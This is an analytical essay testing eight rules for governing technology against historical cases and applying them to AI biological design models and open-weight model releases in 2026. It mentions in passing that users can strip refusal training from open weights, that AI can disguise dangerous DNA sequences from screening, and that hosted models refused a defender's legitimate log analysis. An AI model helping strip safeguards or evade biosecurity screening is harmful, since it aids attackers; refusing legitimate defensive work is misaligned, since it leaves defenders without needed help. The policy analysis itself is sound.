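Both collections support the claim that people can leave valuable technologies unbuilt, but neither can be used to estimate a success rate. Their compilers doubt the pattern will apply easily to AI. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses until it was finished, which isn't true of AI. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might threaten everyone, so controls that stopped most builders could still fail.

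### Solar power

Six of the rules can be tested on earlier technologies: develop what lowers risk sooner, favour defence, avoid irreversible steps, go no faster than you can learn, spread power, and hold back when you would be acting alone. The other two, on tools and on helpful AI, have no close equivalent before AI. A rule passes if following it, given what was known at the time, would have left people better off.

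In April 2000, Germany began guaranteeing owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour they produced over 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Climate scientists had been warning about carbon dioxide since the 1970s, and engineers knew that panels got cheaper as factories made more of them, but nobody knew how long the price would keep falling.

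The subsidy clearly satisfied the rule about bringing forward what lowers risk, because solar power is a substitute for coal. It also satisfied two other rules, because an owner who regrets buying a panel can take it down, and households can own panels without depending on a large company.

Adjusted for inflation, the price of solar panels fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. The nuclear part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the 2020 cost of electricity from large new American solar farms at $29–42 per megawatt-hour, compared with $65–159 for coal. Germany deserves only part of the credit, because Japan had subsidised panels earlier and Chinese factories later cut costs greatly. The policy made emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, but the world still emits about 50% more carbon dioxide than it did in 2000.

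Solar power is an easy test for this rule because low-emission technology inspired it. Sandbrink and colleagues use that technology as their model of how to manage the timing of inventions, so the rule should fit solar power.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In the 1930s, refrigerator makers switched from ammonia to CFCs, which chemists knew were neither poisonous nor flammable. The rule of bringing forward safer substitutes would have favored the switch. That was bad advice, because nobody yet knew that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

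In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would release chlorine in the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs last for decades in the air, so the rule against irreversible steps supported cutting production before the damage was obvious. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had published the measurements that settled the cause.

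The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. As the evidence grew stronger, governments revised the treaty to require a complete phase-out, much as an adaptive speed limit would work. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

Countries have since phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. A United Nations assessment in 2022 expected the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2066. Researchers also have an unusually good estimate of what would have happened without the controls. In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated that world and found that it would have lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

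There was some cheating on the CFC ban. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Monitoring stations can detect CFCs from far away, and a few years of cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, which fits Bostrom's view of imperfect bans.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

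By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. They did not know whether such bacteria could spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked other biologists worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The American government turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing the rules a few years later.

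This closely follows the rule of going no faster than you can learn. The pause lasted about seven months, and researchers tested their fears in the years that followed. In 1979, for instance, an experiment on mice showed that bacteria carrying the DNA of a cancer virus were far less dangerous than the virus itself. Patients also lost little because of the restraint. A company produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982.

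Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public outbreak, but the danger may have been so small that the precautions prevented nothing. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to see the response as an overreaction. Even so, the scientists acted reasonably given what they knew.

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons, so Asilomar is evidence about careful researchers, not hostile ones. Vermeer nevertheless thinks the governance of genetic engineering could be a model for governing AI that is easy to access but may pose great risks.

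### Civil nuclear power

France and Germany made opposite decisions about nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government launched a huge reactor-building programme without a public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear power came to produce about 70% of the country's electricity. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last one in April 2023.

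The United States took a third course: it kept building nuclear plants while regulators added safety requirements, sometimes to plants already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share levelled off at about 20%.

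The rules conflict on nuclear power. It replaces coal, which kills many more people, so the rule about lowering risk favours building reactors. A strong precautionary principle favours stopping, because nobody can prove that a reactor is safe. Collingridge's signs of inflexibility also count against reactors, which are large, expensive and slow to build.

By 2011 Germany had good evidence about the death rates. In 2007 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, had published estimates that coal caused hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. AI Impacts uses more recent figures of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power.

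It also cites an estimate of the effects of closing half of Germany's reactors. Each year, the closures added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution. They saved $0.2 billion by reducing nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. Even without counting the deaths, the losses were 17 times the gains.

The result is still disputed, partly because people disagree about how much weight to give very rare accidents and the risk that civilian reactors help more countries build bombs. AI Impacts' estimates for the United States also depend on which fuel the reactors replace. If reactors supplied another fifth of the country's electricity, they would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year by replacing coal but only about 2,000 by replacing gas. The estimated saving of $16 billion a year depends on building reactors much more cheaply than American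 companies do now.

Restraint on nuclear power was also hard to undo. With few orders, engineers had little chance to improve their designs, and countries still build reactor types that date from before 1970. A government that changes its mind therefore has worse options than it had at the start.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs unreliable weapons for a country that already had nuclear ones, and feared that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning biological weapons.

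The ban followed the advice to slow developments that raise risk and to avoid releasing anything that can't be recalled. But the convention had no inspectors. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme soon after signing, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the work, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

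The rule about holding back was good advice for the United States, even though the Soviet Union did not follow it. The United States gave up little by stopping, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war. Restarting the American programme would have added more places where an accident could happen without making the Soviet programme any safer. Sceptics of restraint could still call this their best example, since only one side kept its promise, and it does show that a signature is not enough.

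Soviet mistrust may have made matters worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon had stopped. Inspectors could have reassured each side that the other was complying, as well as caught violations.

### Public encryption

Until the 1970s, governments controlled most advanced work on secret codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and others soon turned the idea into practical encryption. American officials feared that criminals and foreign armies would use it. For most of the 1990s, the government limited exported software to short keys, and in 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode calls.

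The rules of favouring defence and spreading power both supported allowing strong encryption, because it protects ordinary users' messages and gives no central authority a way to read them. Opponents argued that nobody could take the software back once criminals had it. By 1996 people had good information about this trade-off. That year a US National Research Council committee, some of whose members had heard classified evidence, concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

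The export controls did not keep knowledge of encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann released free encryption software in 1991, copies spread abroad, and his supporters later exported the program legally as a printed book. The short 40-bit keys allowed for export also weakened ordinary security. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days using spare computers.

The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, and almost all web pages that people visit are now encrypted in transit. The limits had seemed easy to reverse, but they did harm long afterwards because programmers had never removed the weak export keys from many browsers and websites. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick this software into using those keys.

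The overall result is disputed, because police forces still argue that encryption hides terrorists and people who abuse children, and nobody has a reliable count of the crimes it has helped or prevented. Few people defend the export limits, though. Vermeer advises caution about copying this model of governance for AI that could do great harm.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

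OpenAI knew that its model's text was convincing but not whether anyone would misuse it. The rule about learning favoured releasing the model in stages. So did the rule about irreversible steps, because nobody can recall published parameters. Researchers who wanted to spread power objected that secrecy would stop outsiders from checking the company's claims.

The nine months produced some useful measurements. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. By that measure, the last step added little danger. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, and it built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text.

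OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 from the public much longer. In August 2019, two computer science graduates published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of computing power. The low level of misuse might mean that the staged release worked, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that fraudsters had not yet learned to use it. Critics thought the company had exaggerated the risk to attract attention. Supporters of the staged release valued it as practice for later models, where the stakes would be higher.

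### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist of left-handed components, and natural DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Biologists can already make some mirror molecules, and several had hoped to build a whole mirror cell.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might not attack it either. If it escaped, it could spread through soil and oceans and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that making one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless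 new evidence showed it to be safe.

Several rules favor not making mirror bacteria. Nobody could retrieve a mirror bacterium once it had spread, and experience would be a terrible way to learn whether it was dangerous. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since one optimistic laboratory could decide for everyone. Avoiding mirror bacteria also means giving up little, because chemists can make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without a living mirror cell.

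Some researchers have already changed course, including Kate Adamala, one of the 38, who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The warning came before any company had products or revenue to defend, so scientists could act while control was still easy.

Nobody has announced a mirror bacterium, but none was expected by now. The case shows that scientists can agree on restraint early. Until a laboratory is able to make such a bacterium, it won't be clear whether the restraint will last.

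### Verdicts

The table counts the second of the two decisions about CFCs, because the first failed through ignorance.

| Case | What the main rules advised | What people did | Verdict on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Bring it forward | Subsidised it | Right |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1974 | Cut production before proof | Cut some uses in 1978, and agreed a treaty in 1987 | Right |
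| Recombinant DNA | Expand only as evidence comes in | Paused, then graded the precautions | Right given what they knew; benefit disputed |
| Civil nuclear power | Lower risk: build. Strong precaution: stop | France built, Germany and Italy stopped | Lower risk right, strong precaution wrong; disputed |
| Soviet biological weapons | Ban them | Signed a ban, which the Soviet Union broke | Right, but nobody could enforce it |
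| Public encryption | Favour defence: release | Limited exports until 2000 | Right; disputed |
| GPT-2 | Release in stages | Released it over nine months | Disputed |
| Mirror life | Do not build it | Mostly refrained so far | Too early to tell |

Only three verdicts are undisputed. The rules would score seven out of seven if every disputed verdict went in their favour, counting nuclear power for the rule about lowering risk, and three out of seven if every one went against them. Coin flips would match the first score 0.8% of the time and match or beat the second 77% of the time. The evidence therefore depends almost entirely on judgements about which reasonable people differ. The eight cases are also famous, and people tend to remember successes and scandals better than mistakes that drew little attention.

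The rule about lowering risk failed when manufacturers adopted CFCs in the 1930s, because nobody had thought of ozone damage and so even careful manufacturers would not have tested for it. The rule about learning had a milder version of the same problem with GPT-2, because nine months of observation could not show what people would eventually do with such models. It worked better for recombinant DNA, where biologists could test for the feared harm directly in mice.

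The rule about slowing dangerous technologies failed when the Soviet Union broke its promise, because there was no means of enforcing it. Restrictions on encryption failed for a similar reason, though those restrictions were a mistake in the first place. Secret laboratories and published mathematics are both hard to control. CFCs were easier to control because they came from a limited number of large factories, left traces in the air and had substitutes that the same companies could sell.

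Germany's nuclear decision fits neither explanation, because the government had the relevant death rates and full control over its own reactors. It removed a rare, frightening risk and accepted more of a common one that attracted much less attention. A rule that counts both risks would have helped only if voters and ministers had been willing to follow it after Fukushima.

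## How the rules fare together on AI today

Decisions about AI can involve all eight rules, because one model may speed up medicine, help criminals and weaken a monopoly at the same time. Germany mainly had to weigh two rules against each other when it closed its reactors. Two of the hardest AI decisions in 2026 are how to develop models that design biological molecules and whether to publish the weights of the most capable general models.

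### Biological design models

A *biological design model* learns patterns in DNA or proteins and proposes new sequences for a laboratory to make. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs worked and killed *E. coli*. Viruses like these might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes a company that used AI to help design a harmless carrier for gene therapy. The carrier delivered DNA to 94% of the neurons in the brains of mice and could lead to treatments for Huntington's disease.

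Similar work could make a dangerous virus worse. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks thinks moderately skilled people can already use AI to alter existing viruses, but that AI can't invent an entirely new one and that attackers would still need supplies governments can control. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself. But according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which scientists outside the United States used its models for work that could make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Anthropic closed their accounts.

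Developers can reduce the risk by leaving dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This makes the model less useful for attacking people, but also for designing vaccines against those viruses. Leaving data out protects best when the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the model on the missing data. Limits on computing power are a poor substitute because, as Hindustan Times notes, a fairly small model can design new phages if it has good biological data.

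### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. The main series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the chatbot group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

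Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%. They overestimated both how many people would succeed and how much the chatbots would help. But so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The chatbot group got further through most of the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

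AI made a much larger difference in work done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on biology problems that required no laboratory work, novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The novices with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted. The study had only 57 participants, and some of them answered many questions, so its exact figures are less reliable than its main result.

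One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work needs practical skill that nobody can get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans think bad advice was also to blame (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). They reread the chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks from Hong's trial. In one task, 60 people in the chatbot group requested materials, but only 29 ended up trying an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the chatbots' mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Even so, correct advice would not have guaranteed success for the 31 whose approach could not have worked.

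The need for practical skill may also become less of a barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. But people still built the laboratory, supplied it and fixed its failures, and the published study doesn't show that novices could use it for dangerous work.

All of this evidence is about chatbots and agents. Design models are probably more useful to people who can already run a laboratory, so a trial with novices can't show how dangerous they are. Someone deciding whether to publish a design model would probably learn more from testing how much it adds to a trained team's work.

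Defences have improved too. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous, but AI can disguise dangerous sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening tools after their makers had updated them to catch these disguises. Two reliably caught even short disguised fragments, beyond what American guidance requires, and further upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still thinks researchers urgently need other methods, because AI will keep getting better at disguising sequences.

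### Releasing the weights of frontier models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them and can no longer monitor or ban users. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, adds that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI also lists benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change it. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

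The harm from publishing a model depends partly on how far ahead it is of the models anyone can already download. Researchers have measured in several ways how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI, internal tests during 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
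| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's May figure is an average since January 2026 and corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. The gap was about 7 points in its earlier measurement. AISI compared release dates instead. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated attacks with many steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

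These figures don't show a clear trend. The general lag grew slightly, AISI's cyber lag shrank, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later put the cyber lag near the top of AISI's range. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half, so a measured lag of four months would be closer to eight. This may be because developers can train for tests they have seen. But the AI newsletter Interconnects points out that simple standard tests don't let models use the software that developers trained them to work with.

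AISI calls the lag a preparation window for defenders. Six months may be enough for organisations that patch quickly, but not for the slowest hospitals. Epoch AI reports a more immediate problem. GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

The lag also affects how much difference one developer can make. Publishing a model no better than GLM-5.3 would give attackers little they don't already have, but publishing the best closed model would permanently remove the whole preparation window.

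### What defenders gain from open weights

In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, its security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The hosted models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the team didn't have to send stolen passwords to another company.

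The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable open-weight model, but weak evidence for publishing the most capable one. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the analysis, though it was months behind the leading closed models. Hosted models could also have done the analysis if their providers had already approved Hugging Face as a defender, but the company would then have had to send them its data. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

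People disagree about the wider effect. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both could be right, since Delangue's argument applies to defences that spread automatically, which many hospitals don't have.

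Open weights also limit the power of a few companies. No provider can cut off a journalist or a foreign government that already has a copy, and competition keeps prices down. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and just over $1 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices also help criminals. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. The laboratories might well profit from restrictions, but their warnings could still be true.

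### Eight verdicts on two directions

The table gives each rule's advice on developing biological design models and on publishing weights well ahead of any that are already open.

| Rule | Biological design models | Publishing frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up what lowers risk | For vaccines and detection; against training on dangerous data | Against |
| Favour defence | Depends on how quickly people can make and distribute treatments | Depends on how quickly users install repairs |
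| Avoid the irreversible | For hosted use; against publishing the most dangerous models | Against |
| Go no faster than you can learn | For staged access, with tests on trained teams | Against until hosted use has revealed the main harms |
| Build helpful AI first | For | For, because it helps safety research |
| Prefer tools to agents | For, if people approve each experiment | No clear verdict, since users can build either |
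| Spread power and add to human work | For wide access | For |
| Hold back if you would be acting alone | Against publishing a dangerous model that others have withheld | Depends on whether a rival is about to publish |

For biology, most of the rules support developing models without the most dangerous data and giving vetted researchers access through a hosted service. They conflict mainly over whether to publish the weights. For general models, the rules conflict more deeply because the decision itself is whether to publish the weights.

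Three other directions need only a line each.

| Direction | Where the rules agree | Where they clash |
|---|---|---|
| AI that finds software flaws | Give it to defenders first | Spreading power favours wider access than defence does |
| Automated AI research | Use it for safety work, with human approval for large training runs | Helpful safety research also speeds up dangerous capabilities |
| AI forecasters | Build them, and test them on questions with known answers | A private forecaster could give its owner too much power |

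### Disagreements about fact and disagreements about value

Better information would resolve some of these clashes. The rule about defence and the rule about irreversible steps give opposite advice on open weights only if defenders gain more than attackers do. Researchers could investigate this by counting the flaws that users repaired with open-weight models and the attacks that criminals carried out with them. The clash over holding back also depends on whether a rival will soon publish something similar. A laboratory may guess wrong, but it will find out within months.

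The conflict between spreading power and avoiding irreversible harm is partly a disagreement about values, which no experiment will settle. Suppose two people agree that publishing a model adds a 1% chance of a terrible cyberattack and removes a 2% chance that one company comes to dominate a country's politics. They could still disagree about whether to publish it, because one thinks the attack would be five times as bad as the domination and the other thinks they would be equally bad.

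In biology, the two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse. One person may want to restrict a design model because they believe it would help attackers a great deal. Another may believe it would help them only slightly, but care more about preventing a pandemic than about getting treatments a year sooner. Evidence from trained teams could change the first person's mind but not necessarily the second's. David Kainer, a computational biologist quoted by Lianhe Zaobao, warns that strict limits could hamper useful research because harmful and legitimate projects often use similar methods.

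### AI as a normal technology

Many people disagree about the facts because they have different pictures of AI as a whole. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant, but they reject treating AI as a separate species. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and advises governments to improve resilience and help AI spread.

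*Resilience* is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It depends largely on defensive technologies such as DNA screening, vaccines and faster software repairs. Unlike a restriction on one company's model, these defenses also work against attackers who use another model or no AI at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor defended this approach again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were answering a critic who accepted that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but thought its unexpected abilities in biology and hacking justified limits on what companies may release. Downes, a Canadian writer on education who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections to such "extraordinary" measures. These measures, the essay argues, tend to restrict people because of anticipated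 harms instead of demonstrated ones, they limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and they bypass the normal processes of government.

The first objection is weakest in cases where the rule about irreversible steps applies most strongly, such as publishing a model, because demonstrating the harm would require publishing it. Measures that improve resilience can also restrict people. Homeland Security News Wire lists a report that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Such rules improve resilience, but they also inconvenience thousands of honest scientists to guard against an attack that hasn't happened.

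A more practical difficulty is that governments have to pay for resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to do so. A preparation window of a few months is also short for a public programme. Britain has made a start with an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times says will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

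People can support resilience without sharing Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that slow early effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. But it concludes that their policies may be right because AI is *not* normal, which makes it more important to keep strengthening defences. *Radical Optionality* similarly looks for policies that suit a broad range of scenarios. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do.

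### Three ways to combine the rules

Someone who takes all eight rules seriously needs a way to decide when they conflict.

A *veto* rules out any option with more than a set chance of irreversible catastrophe, whatever its benefits. This prevents many small advantages from outweighing extinction. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and if it is too low, the veto blocks every option. Sunstein made the same objection to the strong precautionary principle.

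*Weighted scores* let the rules compensate for each other. Take the verdicts on publishing a frontier model's weights, and count each "for" as +1, each "against" as −1 and everything else as 0. If every rule counts equally, the total is −1, so the laboratory shouldn't publish. But the rules about irreversible steps and about learning both count against publishing mainly because nobody can take back published weights. Counting that reason once raises the total to 0. Anyone using scores should therefore check which rules overlap, and decide how much each rule counts before seeing the result.

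A third method is to choose an option that does tolerably well under several views of AI, even if it isn't the best under any of them. This avoids having to decide which view is right. But it requires a list of views worth considering, and adding an extreme view can change which option to choose.

### One decision under three views

Suppose a laboratory has a closed model that is far better at hacking than any open-weight model. It can publish the weights now, offer the model to vetted defenders for six months and then publish, or never publish. It considers three views:

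- *Normal technology*: society adapts, and wide access is mostly useful.
- *Dangerous capabilities*: attackers exploit the model faster than most defenders can respond.
- *Concentrated power*: the main danger is that a few companies or officials control the best AI.

The payoffs below are invented. The last column is the average if the laboratory gives the three views probabilities of 65%, 5% and 30%.

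| Option | Normal technology | Dangerous capabilities | Concentrated power | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 50 | −400 | 80 | 36.5 |
| Publish after six months | 35 | −60 | 50 | 34.75 |
| Never publish | 10 | −10 | −80 | −18 |

The weighted average narrowly favours publishing now, but the result depends on the probability of dangerous capabilities. If the laboratory raises that probability, lowers the probability of normal technology by the same amount and keeps concentrated power at 30%, waiting six months becomes better above about 5.5%. At 10%, waiting is worth 30 and publishing now is worth 14. Hardly anyone could tell 5% from 6% for a question like this, so the weighted average gives little reason to prefer either option.

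A veto on any option that could lose more than 100 eliminates publishing now, even though a loss that large has only a 5% chance of happening. Of the two remaining options, waiting six months has the higher average. A stricter veto, on losses of more than 50, eliminates all three options, including never publishing, which could lose 80 if it let a few companies entrench their power.

The laboratory could look for an option that does tolerably well under every view by requiring each result to be within 60 of the best. Waiting six months passes, since it falls short by 15, 50 and 30. Publishing now fails because it falls short by 390 if capabilities are dangerous, and never publishing fails because it falls short by 160 if power is concentrated. The laboratory can use this method without probabilities as long as it believes the payoffs.

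Leaving out a view can matter more than changing a number. If the laboratory ignored concentrated power, never publishing would have the highest average whenever the probability of dangerous capabilities was above one third. With concentrated power at 30%, never publishing doesn't have the highest average at any probability of dangerous capabilities.

The case for waiting also depends on how much defenders repair during the six months. If they repaired almost nothing, publishing later might lose 200 under the dangerous view instead of 60. The veto on losses above 100 would then rule out every option except never publishing, and no option would be tolerable under every view. If a rival was about to publish an equally capable model, most of the harm would happen anyway, so the laboratory's choice would matter much less.

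### Predictions that could count against a rule

Past technologies are weak evidence for the rules because people choose which cases to cite and judge them in hindsight. Supporters could avoid both problems by publishing predictions now, each with a date, a measurement and a result that would count against the rule. The forecasts for Hong's trial show that this can work. Experts gave specific numbers that turned out to be wrong, so nobody can now claim that everyone expected the result.

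The predictions below are suggestions, and so are their thresholds.

| Direction and rule | Prediction | Indicator | Result that would count against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design models: favour defence | At the end of 2027, screening tools catch 95% of disguised sequences from the newest models | A yearly test that the toolmakers haven't seen | Tools catch fewer than 80%, six months after an update |
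| Open weights: avoid the irreversible | By the end of 2027, criminals carry out a major attack with an open-weight model that hosted safeguards would have blocked | Incident reports that identify the model | Investigators identify the models behind most major attacks and find no such case |
| AI that finds software flaws: favour defence | By June 2027, users have installed repairs for half of the serious flaws that defenders found with early access | Repairs installed within 90 days | Users have installed fewer than a fifth |
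| Automated AI research: build helpful AI first | By the end of 2027, safety methods found by AI work in full-scale training as often as capability methods do | Success rates for both, reported by laboratories | Safety methods succeed less than half as often |
| AI forecasters: build helpful AI first | By the end of 2027, officials given AI forecasts predict events better than colleagues without them | Accuracy in a randomised trial | A large trial finds no improvement |

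A failed prediction should count against the rule only if the test could have detected success. Hong's trial had about 77 people in each group, but a new trial would need roughly 320 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Attacks are harder to study because investigators may not know which model the attacker used. Hugging Face didn't know when it first disclosed its break-in.

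A prediction is also more useful if people with different views expect different results. Suppose supporters of a rule give a result an 80% chance, and critics give it 30%. Someone who began undecided should become about 73% confident that the supporters are right if the result happens, and about 22% confident if it doesn't. If both sides had given it 80%, that person would learn nothing about who was right.

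A laboratory that withholds a model never sees what would have happened if it had released it, so restraint can destroy the evidence in its favour. The lag between closed and open-weight models partly solves this problem, because once an open-weight model catches up, researchers can compare attacks before and after its release and see how much harm the delay had prevented. If the lag in cyber capabilities stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match April's Mythos Preview by about November, though AISI warns that open models may not repeat such a large jump. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that British and American government institutes tested together, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.
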